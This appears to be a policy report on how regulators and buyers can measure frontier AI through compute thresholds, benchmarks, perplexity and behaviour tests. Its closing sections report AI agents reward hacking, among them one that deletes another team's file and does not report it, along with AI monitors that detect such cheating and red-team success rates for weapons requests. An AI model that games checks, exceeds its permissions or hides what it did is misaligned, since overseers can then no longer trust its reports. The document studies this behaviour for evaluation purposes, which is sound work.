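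*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates how much inference it takes to make up for less training. It groups models by training compute and compares how many tokens they needed to reach the same score. The project was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement based on compute thresholds.

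According to the analysis, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to reach the same performance. The token counts for GPQA Diamond imply a smaller increase. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times (1.2 orders of magnitude) more than the 111,300 needed by models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP. Both increases fall within an earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude.

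Token counts also don't measure computation directly, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If the model with less training has a third as many active parameters as the other, processing 14 times as many tokens would take it only about five times as much computation.

Extra inference has diminishing returns. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training might require only 10²⁴ with enough inference. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude more tokens for each order of magnitude less training compute, this would take about 600 times as many tokens, and scores might level off first. However, newer models can generally use more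 tokens before their scores level off.

The cost of inference also matters more to some users than to others. A hospital that produces 10,000 letters a week would notice paying 25 times as much for each one, but someone who needs one workable plan for an attack would pay the extra cost only a few times. A training threshold may therefore be least reliable for rare, deliberate misuse, which is one of the main things frontier laws try to prevent.

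### Small models that can do harm

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) used test results from more than 5,000 openly available models to study how quickly small models are improving. The model size needed to average 35% across six tests fell about tenfold in a year.

This probably overstates the fall in training compute, because developers increasingly train small models on more text. The Commission's guidelines include a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens and another with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion. The smaller model took about 1.7 times as much compute to train as the larger one.

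Puri also estimated how much computation a criminal would need to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and sexual extortion campaigns. Ten older Nvidia V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would be enough even for the highest estimates. Puri assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, but admits nobody has fully proved this.

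A model with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's compute threshold, so most models of that size will fall below it. Lowering the threshold enough to include them would also cover a huge number of harmless models. Restricting access to chips would not work well either, since Puri found that ordinary tasks such as predicting protein structures took more computation than the criminal campaigns. Compute thresholds can help regulators find frontier models, but a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe.

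### How many models a fixed line catches

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow and computation gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models passing 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 passing 10²⁶. Such estimates are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would pass 10²⁵ at three dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

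Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's compute threshold to 10²⁶ because they thought the current one would catch too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They suggested that regulators aim to examine the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

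The same dispute has arisen in the United States. On November 30 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher, and warned that the rule would burden smaller developers. If that estimate is right, the EU's threshold is also far below the compute used to train the leading models.

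### Choosing models to examine and choosing models to buy

A regulator can sensibly use compute to decide which models to examine first. Examining a model that turns out to be harmless wastes some of the regulator's work and gives the developer unnecessary paperwork. The regulator also needs another way to reach dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold, such as the Commission's power to designate models. Compute is a crude filter, but it may be good enough as long as both kinds of mistake can be corrected.

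Training compute is much less useful to a hospital choosing between two models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 have essentially the same training compute, so a buyer comparing them by compute would miss the difference in their safeguards.

Even big changes in a model's behaviour may barely affect its total training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that for Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, training on example answers took about 1% as much compute as the initial training. Developers often teach a model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. If a developer left out that step, the reported total would change by far less than the 30% margin that the Commission allows.

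A newer model trained with less compute might invent fewer drug doses than an older one trained with more, and a careful supplier might reduce the errors further with its own checks. A yes or no is enough to tell the hospital whether a model is above a legal compute threshold, which it may want to know because the developer then has extra duties.

### Moving the line or adding other measures

Regulators could replace the fixed threshold with a relative one, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that such a threshold would cover only 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. Regulators' workload would stay manageable even as training runs grew.

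A relative threshold can exempt a model from scrutiny even though the model is no safer than before. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run. If the largest run uses 10²⁷ FLOP, a new model that uses 2 × 10²⁶ is covered. If the largest run then grows fourfold in a year, the threshold rises to 4 × 10²⁶ and the model is no longer covered. Dropping the model makes sense if society has learned to cope with what it can do, but not if it can still help someone make a weapon. A law could avoid this by applying the relative threshold only to new models and keeping the duties on old ones.

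Developers would also find it harder to plan around a changing threshold. Erben and colleagues add that a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing when to reveal its largest training run. They suggest reviews twice a year, with outside experts' help, and tentatively favour a permanent expert body that would follow the evidence between reviews. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, while limited staff and society's growing resilience are reasons to raise it, so no simple formula can replace the experts' judgement.

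Heim and Koessler suggest supplementing compute with capability tests, which could identify strong models that took little compute, and user numbers, which could identify widely used ones. Neither is available before training, so compute would still be the first measure used. Some recent proposals would instead define the frontier by a direct measure of capability, such as perplexity (how well a model predicts text) or an index of test scores.

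### Checking a declared figure

A regulator has to find out whether developers report their compute accurately and whether they have hidden any large training runs. Erben and colleagues suggest several ways to check a reported figure.

1. Compare the estimate from parameters and tokens with the estimate from chips and hours. The regulator could make a third estimate from the electricity used.
2. Ask the cloud company that rented out the chips. It already keeps records of its customers' use for billing.
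3. Compare the model's test scores with those of models that reported similar compute. An unusually good score would be a reason to investigate.

The first check is the easiest, because the EU can already request the information. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the check would not catch a developer that understated its total by 20% to stay below the threshold. Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible enough to be evidence of a breach. A dishonest developer could also invent consistent numbers, since it supplies all of them.

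Cloud records are better evidence because they come from another company. But they give only an upper limit on training compute, because a customer may use the same chips for training, experiments and serving users. A developer could also split its work among several cloud companies, and some developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as the cloud provider. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need cooperation from other governments.

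Unusually good test scores are the weakest evidence that a developer underreported its compute, because distillation or a better training method would also produce them. They are useful for choosing which developers to question, but they can't prove that anyone lied.

To find hidden training runs, regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. They could also keep a register of large computing clusters, look for undeclared ones with satellite images and energy data, and protect employees who report violations. Researchers have proposed chips that would log their own activity for inspectors, but the technology is not ready, and it would need agreement among governments, chipmakers and developers.

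Developers currently don't usually publish a training compute figure that the public can check. Erben and colleagues described it as unusual for developers to report training compute in 2025, and the transparency index found that it was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. California's basic report doesn't include it, even though the law uses compute to determine which models it covers. Reporting would have to improve before a regulator could set a relative threshold, because the regulator would need to know the size of the largest training run.

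## When can capability scores be compared across models?

After using training compute to choose which models to examine, a regulator needs to know what each model can do. A capability score measures this directly, based on how well the finished model does on test tasks. But two scores are comparable only if they come from the same test under the same conditions, and changing the conditions can affect a score more than switching models.

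### One model, several scores

OpenAI reported that one of its early reasoning models improved from roughly 20% to 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, when it was allowed 100 times as much inference compute. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed almost the same pattern. Two companies could therefore report scores about 60 points apart for identical models if they allowed different amounts of inference compute.

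Even the same answers can produce very different scores. Suppose a model answers a question six times and gets it right five times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) defines three scores a tester could calculate from those answers.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one answer is right | 5 ÷ 6 | 83% |
| Chance that at least one of four answers is right | Certain, because only one of the six was wrong | 100% |
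| Chance that all four answers are right | 5 ÷ 15 | 33% |

The last figure comes from counting the ways to pick four of the six answers. Only five of the 15 ways leave out the wrong answer. A developer could truthfully report any of the three scores.

Scores also depend on the tools and instructions a model is given. A model that can run code will do better at arithmetic than one that has to work in text, and clearer instructions can raise a score without any change to the model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its context, instructions and tools, which makes misuse hard to anticipate. Safeguards can lower a score, as they apparently did for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench.

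A standard report of a capability score should therefore state:

1. the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on
2. the exact version of the test, and how many questions it has
3. the tools the model could use, and the software that connected it to them
4. the full instructions, including any worked examples
5. the number of attempts, and how the tester combined them into one score
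6. the limit on inference compute, or the amount the model used
7. who or what graded the answers
8. the margin of error
9. whether the test questions could have been in the training data

Reuel and colleagues found that developers often leave out details of how they test their models. Kelly and colleagues report most of these details. They gave the models no tools and no general instructions, collected six answers to each question, and used another AI model to grade the answers.

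Readers can spot a bad comparison if the test conditions are reported, but testers still have to choose those conditions. They can test every model in the same set-up, which may suit some models better than others. Or they can let each developer get the highest score it can from its own model, in which case the score partly measures the developer's effort. A hospital would learn more from a common set-up that resembles its own work, while a regulator worried about misuse would want to know the best result anyone can get.

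### Tests of dangerous capability

Developers test for dangerous capability mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Exam questions about laboratory work are cheap and easy to repeat, but a model can answer them correctly without being able to guide someone through an attack. Trials with people, such as one in which Anthropic asked volunteers to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, resemble the real danger more closely but cost much more.

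In cybersecurity, testers can give a model the whole task. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) describes a simulated corporate network where an AI agent must carry out a 32-step attack. Every agent starts with the same access to the network, which makes the results easier to compare. Long tasks are also harder than separate questions because each step adds another chance to fail. If any failure ended the attack, an agent with a 95% chance of completing each step would complete all 32 steps 19% of the time, compared with 72% for an agent with a 99% chance per step.

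Anterola and colleagues call this the best public proxy for the kind of ability that worries developers, though it does not directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed. They also tried to derive a common numerical threshold for biology, but concluded that there was too little evidence. A regulator could probably get comparable scores for cyberattacks sooner than for biological weapons.

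Even if the companies used the same test, their conclusions would not be comparable, because their risk thresholds differ. When Anterola and colleagues compared the companies' policies in July 2026, Google defined its cyber threshold by the extra harm a model could be expected to cause, while OpenAI defined its thresholds by what a model could do. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" threshold without reaching Google's. Anthropic's February policy had no cyber threshold.

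A low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about a model from 2024, points out that outside testers with limited access may miss abilities that users later find, because users have much more time and can use newer techniques. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. A tester who can't do this may learn how well the filters work but not what the model could do for someone who got around them.

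### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a length of time. It times people as they attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's method assumes that success falls along a smooth curve as tasks get longer. In simplified form,

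*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. Suppose *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1. The model would then succeed at 80% of the tasks that take a person 10 hours and at 33% of those that take 80 hours.

A 40-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a human 40 hours, though the model may need only a fraction of that time. People often misread it as meaning that the model can work alone for 40 hours or can be trusted with a week's work.

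*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. The best models now have a time horizon of about a working week, and that horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). But the trend mainly describes tasks whose results are easy to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

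Time horizons are easy to understand, but equal ratios between them don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

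The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis. Horizons measured on the same tasks are therefore good for tracking progress, and probably for ranking models with very different horizons, but a legal threshold at 40 hours would be much less reliable.

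### Putting different tests on one scale

A composite index combines many tests into one number. A simple average works only if every model has taken every test, since a model that wasn't given the hardest ones would look better than it is. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by using item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different exams.

The method estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each test is at the same time. A simple version, in which scores rise equally steeply on every test, works like this:

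1. Model X takes an easy test and a hard one. It scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one.
2. Convert each score *s* into log-odds, ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)). The scores become about +1 and −1, so the hard test is 2 units harder.
3. Model Y takes only the hard test and scores 50%, which converts to 0. That is 1 unit above X's result on the same test, so Y is 1 unit more capable than X.
4. On the easy test, Y should score 2 units above 0, which converts back to 88%.

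Someone who compared the headline scores would have picked X, with 73%, over Y, with 50%. With hundreds of models and tests, a computer finds the model capabilities and test difficulties that best fit all the scores at once. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, the index can then estimate a model's capability from any subset of the tests.

Predicting a model's score on one test from its score on another assumes that one number can describe its general ability. If a model is excellent at programming and poor at medicine, a prediction based on a hard programming test may be badly wrong for an easy medical test. The estimate of general ability also depends on who chose the tests. A developer that publishes only its best results will raise its model's place on a capability index.

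Small differences on the index mean little because the scores are uncertain. In one version of the data, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from about 152 to 158. The units are arbitrary, so a score needs the name of its scale. Anthropic built its own version of the index largely on internal tests. *Epoch AI*, from the same set of notes, warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

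Different measures can also give different results for the same period. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while progress on METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI used both measures and a composite of mathematics tests, which is safer than relying on one measure.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, publishes another composite, the Intelligence Index. In November 2026 it ranked Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, first and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. But as a coding agent, Neon scored about the same as Fable 5.2 at about half the cost per task, according to the firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A company choosing a coding tool by the overall ranking alone would have missed this.

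### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become before safeguards catch up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen and requires no exam questions.

For each token in the text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

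perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*).

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average negative logarithm is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) ÷ 3 = 1.39, and the exponential of that, the perplexity, is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report the 1.39 instead and call it the loss or log-perplexity.

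*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives OpenAI's log-perplexities as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. These figures describe models after pretraining, the initial training on text.

Perplexity has advantages. It changes smoothly as models improve, and it has no maximum score for models to reach after a year or two. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which training compute does not. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than a tenth of David Sacks's estimate for the leading models, and it means that California's compute threshold may miss some of the most capable models on the market.

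But comparing perplexity across companies is difficult, partly because companies use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. In the example, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/64. Suppose another company's model also gives the text a probability of 1/64, but its tokenizer splits the text into six tokens. Its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, or 2, compared with 4 for the first model. The second model appears twice as good even though both predicted the text equally well.

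Testers can fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, since a given text has the same number of characters for every model. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether it has corrected its figures for this. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not account for the change.

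Choosing the text is harder. Computer code is more predictable than a novel, and a model trained heavily on code will do better on a test made of code. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity depends on the text as well as on the tokenizer and its vocabulary. Companies could agree on a common text, but it would have to be new and secret, because a model that had trained on it would predict it too well.

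The choice of text for measuring perplexity may not matter much if the collection is broad. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of 19 openly available models on three large mixtures of web text, code and other data. The three perplexities were strongly correlated, and using a different mixture hardly changed the main result. The agreement was not always as strong on smaller individual datasets.

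### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal to share data but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their capability scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Faisal gives the figures:

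| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicts text better, but it scores 12 points lower. A limit on loss that gradually tightened would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

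The second drawback is that a limit on loss would be very easy to game. A company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be highly capable.

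Kaplan's third point is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the wait to find better training methods.

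Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, and outsiders can't recompute the capability scores because many of the underlying tests are internal. But Ivanov's independent analysis supports the first objection. Among the 19 open models, capability at a given perplexity still rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's public index, about half as fast as the best open models improved (13.3 points a year). If the leading companies' models followed the same pattern, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would follow it, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to focus on other methods.

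Kaplan would use perplexity alongside a capability score for the finished model, and Pachocki didn't propose it as the only measure either. Perplexity is probably most useful for tracking one company's models over time, provided the company keeps the text and the tokenizer the same. A regulator could not use the published figures to rank companies. Kaplan warns that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can be compared, since each company used its own data and units.

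### How scores expire

In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. If a regulator had required Tier 4 scores in a standard disclosure, the scores would have been useful for little more than a year.

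Older tests stayed useful for longer. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without having seen the answers in advance. Near that limit, a one-point gap between two models may be due more to the faulty questions than to a difference in ability.

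Failing a basic biology test can show that a model is unlikely to help an attacker much. Once every model passes, the test is saturated and can no longer provide that reassurance about any of them. It also doesn't show how far a model's abilities exceed the test. A standard therefore needs a supply of harder tests for dangerous capabilities, and some models should take both the old and new tests so that item response theory can put scores from both on a common scale.

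### Contamination and selective reporting

Contamination means a model has seen the test questions or answers during training, so a high score may reflect memorization rather than capability. The transparency index found that companies disclose little about this, so outsiders have to look for indirect evidence.

To check for contamination, where a model has seen a test's questions in training, researchers can write new questions that closely match the old ones and see whether scores fall. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for GSM8k, a widely used test of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new questions, and models that could reproduce the old questions more readily tended to lose more. Many of the leading models showed little or no drop. Contamination therefore raised some models' scores more than others, which distorts comparisons between them.

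Test makers can also keep questions private. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. Private questions make it harder to train on the test, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so the tester has to trust the developer not to keep them.

Selective reporting can mislead even when every published score is accurate. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, let developers test models privately and choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4.

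Testing many versions of a model raises the best score even if none of them is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will be about 4 points too high on average. A rival that tests one version and publishes the result gets no such advantage. To prevent this, a standard could require developers to register each test before running it and to report every result.

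### Best-case and dependable performance

Most capability scores describe what a model can do on a good attempt. Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure how dependably models do easy things, such as counting the mugs in a picture or sorting a list. Its 544 questions come in 136 groups, each with one question and three close variants. To pass a group under the strictest measure, a model has to answer all four questions correctly four times each.

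The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they passed an average of only 86% of the groups under the strictest measure.

The drop would have been larger if errors were random. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure was 86%, which suggests that the models fail repeatedly on the same few questions and are very dependable on the rest. This helps a buyer, because a known weakness is easier to guard against than errors that could appear anywhere.

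Models with nearly equal best-case scores also differed in dependability. Each of 12 representative models got at least one of the 16 answers right in 98.5% or more of the groups. When all 16 had to be right, their scores ranged from 19% to 92%.

These figures don't give the error rate on everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it. That makes the test harder for AI than a random set of easy questions. People answered only 91% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had thrown out those that more than one person in four got wrong. Nobody tested whether the same people would give the same answers if asked four times.

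A regulator worried about misuse needs to know the model's best performance with good tools, many attempts and no safeguards. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in a piece of software on 10% of its attempts. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked has a 96% chance of finding one within 30 attempts. A report that gave only the 10% would make the model look much safer than it is.

A hospital that uses a model to write discharge letters needs the floor score, because it sends each letter once and a patient may act on it. If the model gets a dose wrong, it doesn't help that a second try would have been right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A hospital whose letters draw on scanned charts or handwritten notes should therefore test the model on those separately.

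## Can tests show how a model behaves and how well its safeguards hold?

Two models can have the same capability scores and still differ in risk. Suppose the hospital asks two models to check each discharge letter against the patient's record before sending it. Both can do the check, but one sometimes skips it and reports that everything matched. A capability test would rate them equally, because both succeed when they try. They differ in behaviour, meaning how often they cheat, deceive their users or exceed their permissions when they could have done otherwise.

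Equally capable models can also differ in how easily people can misuse them. If two models are capable enough in biology to help someone make a toxin, a regulator will want to know how often each model's safeguards fail against a person determined to get past them.

### Gray Swan's cheating scores

The clearest public comparison of behaviour is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in early December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures "reward hacking", the researchers' term for cheating on a task in order to pass its checks. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which an agent cheated and averages it over 25 scenarios. It has tested 20 models, including these:

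| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Scores vary widely even between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. A buyer therefore can't judge a model by its developer or by an earlier version's score.

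Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the results because it sells private evaluations to AI developers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It might want to please potential customers, and it might gain business if buyers worry about unsafe models. It pays for the public tests itself, has a written policy on conflicts of interest, and publishes the results for each model and environment. It is also developing benchmarks with Nvidia, but an Nvidia model did worst on one of the tracker's other tests, which is mildly reassuring.

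### What counts as cheating

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

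Other testers define cheating differently. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating in its cybersecurity tests if it goes outside the test's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Under that definition, the deletion might not count as cheating unless the task's scope or rules had excluded it.

Testers also have to detect the cheating. AISI uses an AI monitor to read the full record of each run, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detection methods on programming tasks: running extra hidden tests, checking whether the agent had edited the test files, and asking an AI judge. The judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and the hidden tests added little.

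Testers can also build a detectable cheat into each task, so that a program can record whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a set of command-line tasks. No judge has to decide whether the agent used the planted cheat, but the program could miss other kinds of cheating that the tester did not plan for.

A cheating rate depends on what the tester divides by. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, passes 100 and cheats on 30 of those it passes. A tester could report that it cheated in 3% of runs or in 30% of successful runs. Published audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, use different denominators. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs and cites an earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST that found it in 0.3% of logs. The two audits probably also covered different models, so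 the denominator explains only part of the gap.

### How certain the scores are

Suppose a tester ran each model 1,000 times. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would then mean 8 runs with cheating, and Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% would mean 41. If the tester repeated the whole exercise, the counts would come out slightly different by chance. A 95% confidence interval shows how much this matters: a tester who calculates such intervals for many tests will capture the true rate in about 95% of them. For an observed rate *p* in *n* independent runs, one standard formula for the two ends of the interval is

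(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

This gives about 0.4% to 1.6% for Astra and 3.0% to 5.5% for Fable 5.2. The intervals don't overlap, so Astra looks clearly better.

But the runs are not independent, because they come from only 25 scenarios. With 1,000 runs, each scenario would be run 40 times. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. If the tester had left that scenario out, the same model would have scored 0%.

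Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario. The value *r* measures how alike the runs within a scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than any other runs) to 1 (identical). With 40 runs per scenario and an *r* of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8, so the 1,000 runs carry as much information as about 114 independent ones.

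| | Score | Interval if all runs are independent | Interval if *r* is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.4% to 1.6% | 0.1% to 4.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 3.0% to 5.5% | 1.7% to 9.5% |

The intervals now overlap. The value of 0.2 is only an assumption, but the published uncertainty is also large. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, the same as Fable 5.2.

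The tester would need more scenarios, because more runs of the same 25 would barely help. With *r* at 0.2, even a million runs of those scenarios would give no more information than 125 independent runs.

One model may behave better than another even if their intervals overlap. Fable 5.2 and Astra faced the same scenarios, so a tester can compare them one scenario at a time. The difference would be convincing if Fable 5.2 cheated more than Astra in many scenarios, but not if nearly all of its cheating came from one. Testers don't need this comparison for Gemini 3.8 Flash, because its 62.8% is much too far from the leaders' scores for the gap to be chance.

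Even a score of zero should be reported with a confidence interval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That is a large improvement, but zero cases in, say, 100 independent runs would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

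A standard for behaviour scores should therefore require the number of runs, the number of scenarios, the result for each scenario, and an interval that accounts for the clustering. It should also fix the definition of cheating and the denominator. The hospital's work would still differ from the test scenarios, so a score of 4.1% doesn't mean that the model will cheat on 4.1% of its letters.

### How testers measure resistance to misuse

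In red teaming, testers play the attacker to test a model's safeguards, and they usually report the share of attempts that succeed. In Gray Swan's tests, single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 5.7%.

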